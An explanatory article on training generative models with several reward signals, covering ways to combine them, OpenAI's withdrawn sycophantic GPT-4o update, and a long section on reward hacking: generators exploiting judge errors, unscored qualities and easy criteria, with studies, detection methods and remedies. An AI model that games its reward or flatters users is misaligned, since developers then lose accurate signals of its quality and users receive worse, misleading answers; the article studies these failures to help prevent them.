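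Averaging can also improve a generator without giving users any control, as it did when Ban and colleagues averaged their versions of FLUX.2-dev with and without the veto. The averaged model won 66.0% of comparisons with the original, while the two versions won 63.5% and 64.2%. Those differences are within the margin of error, but the averaged model also came first with PickScore, which makes the benefit more believable. Both versions learned from the same three scores, so the result doesn't show that averaging works as well for models trained on conflicting rewards.

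**Combining models while sampling.** Zhang and colleagues keep the image generators separate and combine their predictions at each denoising step. Each generator predicts a bell curve for the next, slightly cleaner image, with a mean and a variance. The combined curve is:

1 / new variance = sum of (weight / variance)

new mean = new variance × sum of (weight × mean / variance)

If the variances are equal, the new mean is the weighted average of the generators' means. Suppose a generator trained for aesthetics predicts 0.40 for one value in the image and a generator trained for faithfulness predicts 0.60. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined prediction is 0.45. If the variances differ, the more certain generator, which has the smaller variance, has more influence than its weight alone would give it.

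The method needs no scores or further training when the weights change. Zhang and colleagues prove that it gives the exact solution to a version of the training problem in which each denoising step has its own objective. Ordinary fine-tuning instead optimizes a weighted reward for the finished image, so the two methods can produce different images. Sampling is slower because every generator has to run at each step, so with three generators each step takes about three times as much computation.

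Whichever method a developer chooses, users should control only the trade-offs that are safe to leave to them. For example, an application could offer a slider between brief and detailed answers but keep the weight on safety fixed. The developer then needs to test the slider at both ends and in the middle.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even carefully chosen weights can stop working when a developer adds another reward signal. OpenAI described such a case in unusual detail after it withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had made the model sycophantic.

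OpenAI reported the sequence of events as fact. The update combined the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The combined model did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

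OpenAI was less certain about the cause. It believed the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, and its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A simple example with invented scores shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose an honest response gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 from a model of user ratings, while a flattering response gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest response scores higher on the primary reward alone. If the developer adds the user score with any weight above 0.4, the flattering response scores higher, even though the weight on the primary reward hasn't changed.

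But OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights or compare models trained with and without the new signal, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It also doesn't show that each change was harmless on its own, because the tests of the individual changes may have missed sycophancy too. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time and measure sycophancy in each version.

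There is better evidence that the tests failed. OpenAI's user tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on these ratings encourages flattery, which then improves the user test results. After the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the user tests look good.

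### A procedure for choosing weights

1. **State the acceptable exchanges.** Before training, the developer should write down how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, in units that people understand. For the mathematics model, the rule might be to accept up to 5 percentage points more over-long answers for each extra point of accuracy. Requirements with no acceptable exchange, such as refusing to give instructions for a weapon, need a veto or a product instead of a weight.

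2. **Try several settings, far enough apart to matter.** The *GDPO* results suggest including a weight of a quarter or less and a version with a conditional reward. On the average of the five tests, moving from a plain length weight of 1 to 0.25 cost 2.8 points of over-long answers for each point of accuracy. Moving from there to the conditional reward with a weight of 1 cost 3 points, and lowering that weight to 0.25 cost about 11. Under the rule above, the developer would choose the conditional reward with a weight of 1. If the best settings are close, the developer should repeat those runs to check that the difference isn't chance.

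3. **Inspect each dimension separately.** An average total can rise while one quality collapses, so the developer should compare every score with its value before training. People should also read a sample of responses and look for faults that no score covers. At least one test should use different judges or data from the reward, because a test based on the same signal will share its mistakes.

4. **Recheck after adding or changing a signal.** A new score changes the influence of all the others, even if their weights stay the same. The developer should train one version with the new signal and one without it, then repeat the full set of tests on both. When several changes go into one release, the combined model needs its own tests, including for behaviour that the new signal might encourage. Replacing a scorer calls for the same check, because the new one may have a different range or a different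 idea of what deserves a high score.

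## How generators exploit the scores

Training pushes a generator toward whatever the reward scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. If a judge gives full marks to a response that only mentions the right topic, the generator can score higher by mentioning topics than by explaining them. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward rises, but the quality it should measure stays the same or gets worse.

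### When a rising reward counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true quality, which is what the developer wants. Almost no reward meets this condition, even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A generator that always produces the second response has an average reward of 0.5 and a true quality of 0.9. If training makes it produce the first response 60% of the time and the third 40%, its reward rises to 0.6 but its true quality falls to 0.6.

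*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition of reward hacking also needs a reasonable reward and a threshold for true quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition as two conditions. The reward must correlate with true quality on the original generator's responses, and maximising it must leave true quality below the original generator's. Many researchers also use the term for a milder case, in which the reward rises but true quality stays flat. A developer has to compare the trained generator's true quality with the original's to tell the two cases apart.

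### Three causes

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer errs on unusual responses | A judge credits a criterion that the response only partly meets | Have stronger judges apply the same criteria |
| Nobody scores a quality | An answer becomes more complete but less accurate | Have judges compare responses without the rubric |
| Easy points replace essential ones | An image editor returns the original picture almost unchanged | Keep the criteria and change the combination rule |

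*Trust Your Critic* (2026) trained an image editor on a combination of two scores, one for carrying out the requested edit and one for staying consistent with the source image. The editor learned to copy the source with little editing, which produced high consistency scores. Both scores could be accurate for such an image, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't fix the problem.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the first two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three newer models checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

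| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even a judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria wrongly awarded a sizeable share of its new credit. The rising rates for GPT-4o-mini are harder to interpret because random errors make up more of the new credit as real improvement slows, so the rate could rise without any further exploitation. HealthBench results are better evidence of harm. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the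 end.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated or unsupported. In the rest, the response covered a related point instead of the required one.

The second cause persisted even with the better judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

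### Whether several scores are harder to exploit than one

Adding another scorer for the same quality, or a score for a different quality, helps only if the new score doesn't share the old one's mistake.

For several judges of one quality, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

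variance of the average's error = variance of one judge's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging four independent judges cuts the variance to 25% of a single judge's. If the judges have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. By the same calculation, nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44 reduce the variance only as much as two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from a panel of language models with this problem.

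Comparing the judges doesn't reveal their shared errors. If all four overrate lists by the same amount, they agree about lists. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't identify this shared error, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on summaries and chat responses. They built groups of five reward models that were either pretrained separately or differed only in the final fine-tuning. They used each group, and single models, to pick the best of many candidate summaries. A larger scoring model rated the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% when a group with shared pretraining did, and 90% when a separately pretrained group did. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also attributes the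 weaker result for groups with shared pretraining to the tendency of models fine-tuned from one base to share errors.

Even the more varied groups of reward models failed when every member made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists. In the human-labelled data, 8% did, and preferred responses contained lists no more often than rejected ones. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries and increased copying from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, so they had fewer details that could be wrong.

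Scores for different qualities work in a similar way. Suppose removing the background of an image raises its object-detection score by 0.1 and lowers its aesthetic score by 0.2. If the two scores have equal weight, the combined reward falls, so the generator gains nothing from this shortcut. But if drawing a sixth finger on a hand changes neither score, combining them does not prevent that error.

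*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the first case. Models trained on GenEval, the object-detection test, produced the requested objects with missing or simplified backgrounds. Adding a human-preference score gave richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts, but they could still become dominant if training continued long enough.

### What Janus-Pro learned from different rewards

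The second case comes from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, a January 2026 study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that produces pictures as sequences of tokens, for up to about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards.

Training on HPS, a human-preference scorer, first produced vivid backgrounds, then oversaturated, unrealistic colours, and the images matched their prompts less well. Test scores in this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on an object detector produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Training on both gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. Under every reward, the generator produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human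 body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, the researchers tested scorers on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had found visible distortions, called artifacts, in only one.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
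| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Scorers with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. The object detector tied on 143 pairs and was right on 46 of the other 59, so distortions usually didn't change its score. HPS never tied, but its 53% accuracy over 202 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the distorted image the higher score in about 60% of pairs, so training on either could encourage distortions. Combining HPS with the detector can't add information that is missing from both scores.

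**ArtifactReward** is the researchers' own scorer. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The researchers used a program to improve the question with about 200 labelled images, without fine-tuning the model. The program found images that the model had misjudged, generated new wordings in response to those errors, and kept the ones that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

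The next table shows how the trained generators scored on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores each image. The number after each arrow is the result with ArtifactReward added to the same training.

| Generator size and reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| 1B, object detector | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
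| 1B, both | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| 7B, object detector | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| 7B, both | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

The 7B generator trained on HPS is the clearest case of hacking by the strict definition. Its aesthetic score rose, but its realism and match to the prompt fell below the untrained generator's. The 1B generator improved on all three measures under every reward, despite its visible distortions. It started from a much lower level, so training could improve its images overall and still exploit what the scorers fail to detect.

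Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten setups the researchers tested, four of which are not in the table. It lowered aesthetics in seven, including every setup that used HPS. The researchers attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour, which is plausible. Whether the gain in realism justifies the loss in aesthetics depends on how the qualities are weighted. WISE's overall score gives realism twice the weight of aesthetics, and it rose in all ten setups. If all three qualities had equal weight, the overall score of the 7B generator trained on both rewards would have fallen slightly.

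ArtifactReward worked as an added score, but Ban and colleagues found that their fault detectors worked much better as a veto. The difference may come from the generators. Janus-Pro often produced distortions, so it could learn a lot from a score for avoiding them, while a stronger generator such as FLUX.2-dev has less to gain. Testing ArtifactReward as a veto on Janus-Pro would help check this explanation.

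### Medical answers that score higher and help less

The text study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), concerns the third cause. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised coverage but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, as scored on separate physician-written criteria.

The researchers checked several explanations for the fall besides length and weights. Ordinary supervised training on example responses from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so poor training data wasn't the cause. The fall also appeared when two judges compared responses without a rubric. They preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

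The harm also appeared early in training. In a repeat of the training on a smaller test set, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, the researchers' remedy, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

ProRubric rewrites each group of criteria as one description with a failure clause. The clause matters for harms that no criterion mentions. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer, the weighted sum hardly changed, but ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8 points. A larger, 8B model reached an appropriateness of 45.8 when trained with ProRubric, compared with 29.5 with the weighted sum. Across seven benchmarks in four fields, the 4B model averaged 46.9 with ProRubric, compared with 45.6 with the weighted sum and 39.2 before training. The lead over the weighted sum is small, but it appeared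 in all three pairs of runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the combination rule. Another experiment in the latter paper suggests that both explanations are right. In it, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

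| Reward | Appropriateness | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained about 8 points, changing to one overall score gained about 11, and doing both gained 18. The combined gain is close to the sum of the other two, as it would be if the causes were largely separate. The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so it probably helps less with faults that a developer hasn't anticipated. The best version was still 10 points below the untrained model.

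### Finding the problem during training

Tracking each dimension separately can reveal failures that a single score misses. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on the preference scorer HPSv3. When asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Separate rubric scores showed good visual quality but failures on the prompt's details and structure.

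Simple measurements can supplement the scores. For images, *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. These take very little compute and could have revealed the oversaturation in Janus-Pro, though not the extra limbs. For text, a program can count words, lists and repeated phrases.

**Evaluation should include judges not used in training.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the other's stays at 0.6, the gain probably comes from the training judge's errors. At least one outside judge should also grade without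 the rubric, because judges using the same rubric can miss the same things.

**Evaluations should compare the trained generator with the original on the same prompts.** People should make some of these comparisons without knowing which generator produced which response. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared images from three training methods on 30 prompts, and the paper's own method received 51.4% of the preferences. This suggests that it beat the other two methods, but the original generator wasn't among the choices, so the comparison can't show whether training improved the images.

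**Reading samples** reveals faults that nobody thought to measure, and counting them then shows how common they are. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copying by reading responses, then wrote programs to count them. Ban and colleagues similarly developed their two detectors from a review of 205 failures. The faults vary with the scorer, so one list of known problems isn't enough. Ban and colleagues found a drift towards photographs, whereas *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a drift towards animation.

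Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They show the generator the rubric along with the prompt, sample ten responses, and measure the probability it assigns to those responses when given only the prompt. As the generator learns to satisfy the rubric, adding the rubric to the prompt changes its responses less. In all four training runs, this measure was at its best within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop. The check takes little compute, but it can't reveal a quality that the rubric leaves out.

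A developer can test these alarms by deliberately creating a problem for them to detect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add biases to a judge so that they can identify when the generator begins to exploit them. They use this setup to study an AI agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

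### How far to trust automatic judges

A judge can share the training reward's errors even if it is a different model. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their generators with a larger scorer trained on the same human choices as the reward models. They found more reward hacking when the judge was a general language model that hadn't been trained on those choices. Similarly, in the medical study, appropriateness fell by 8 points when the judge came from the training judge's model family, but by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same responses.

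Independent judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the untrained model with the one trained on a weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. The next table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
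| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges found that training harmed the medical answers and improved the writing. They reached opposite conclusions about the science answers. The trained model's answers there were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more credit for completeness. Averaging the two verdicts would hide this disagreement. The developer has to decide whether completeness or focus matters more for the product, preferably after asking its users.

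A judge's agreement with people doesn't fully protect against exploitation. On HealthBench's physician-labelled examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex responses, it scored 0.45 against the average physician's 0.57. Such tests also use a fixed set of responses, while training keeps producing new ones that exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. Automatic judges are useful for frequent checks, but the decision to release a generator needs fresh human comparisons.

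### Choosing a remedy

**Stopping early** takes almost no extra effort if the developer saves versions during training and has a reliable measure for choosing between them. It would have preserved the HealthBench gain that Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model later lost. It would have helped much less with the weighted sum of medical criteria, because most of the damage came within 50 steps. Early stopping works only when the generator really improves before it starts exploiting the scores.

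**A stronger drift penalty** is also cheap, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers increased the penalty's multiplier for two rewards:

| Multiplier | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
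| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 26.6 |

The penalty worked better with ProRubric, the better reward, than with the weighted sum. With the weighted sum, a multiplier of 0.01 removed most of the coverage gain but hardly restored appropriateness. The same multiplier with ProRubric kept almost half of the coverage gain and left appropriateness only 6 points below the untrained model's.

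For images, Liang and colleagues found that the penalty mainly slowed training. Generators trained with and without it showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar rewards. The *Flow-GRPO* experiments were more favourable to the penalty, so its benefit probably depends on the reward and the length of training.

The evidence for using **a better judge** is stronger. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free comparisons, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, the stronger judge costs much more to run on every response, and it doesn't add missing criteria.

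**A new score** is the natural remedy when a developer reads samples and finds a fault that no existing score measures. ArtifactReward needed only about 200 labelled images, plus one extra model call for each training image. But adding a score slows progress on the others. Liang and colleagues' generator reached 0.98 on GenEval when they trained it on GenEval alone, but 0.92 after the same number of steps when they included two other scores. The generator may also learn to exploit the new score, so a developer should test it as a veto too. If the existing criteria already cover the fault, changing the rule that combines the scores takes fewer resources and adds no new criterion to judge.

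**Refreshing the scorers** with judgements of the current generator's responses is partly supported by Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Their reward models agreed on ordinary responses but disagreed more as training moved the generator away from them, so the old judgements were no longer enough to determine which new responses were better. Direct evidence is more limited. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, suggest updating rubrics during training but leave testing this to future work. Refreshing is also the most expensive remedy here, because people have to judge new responses each time.
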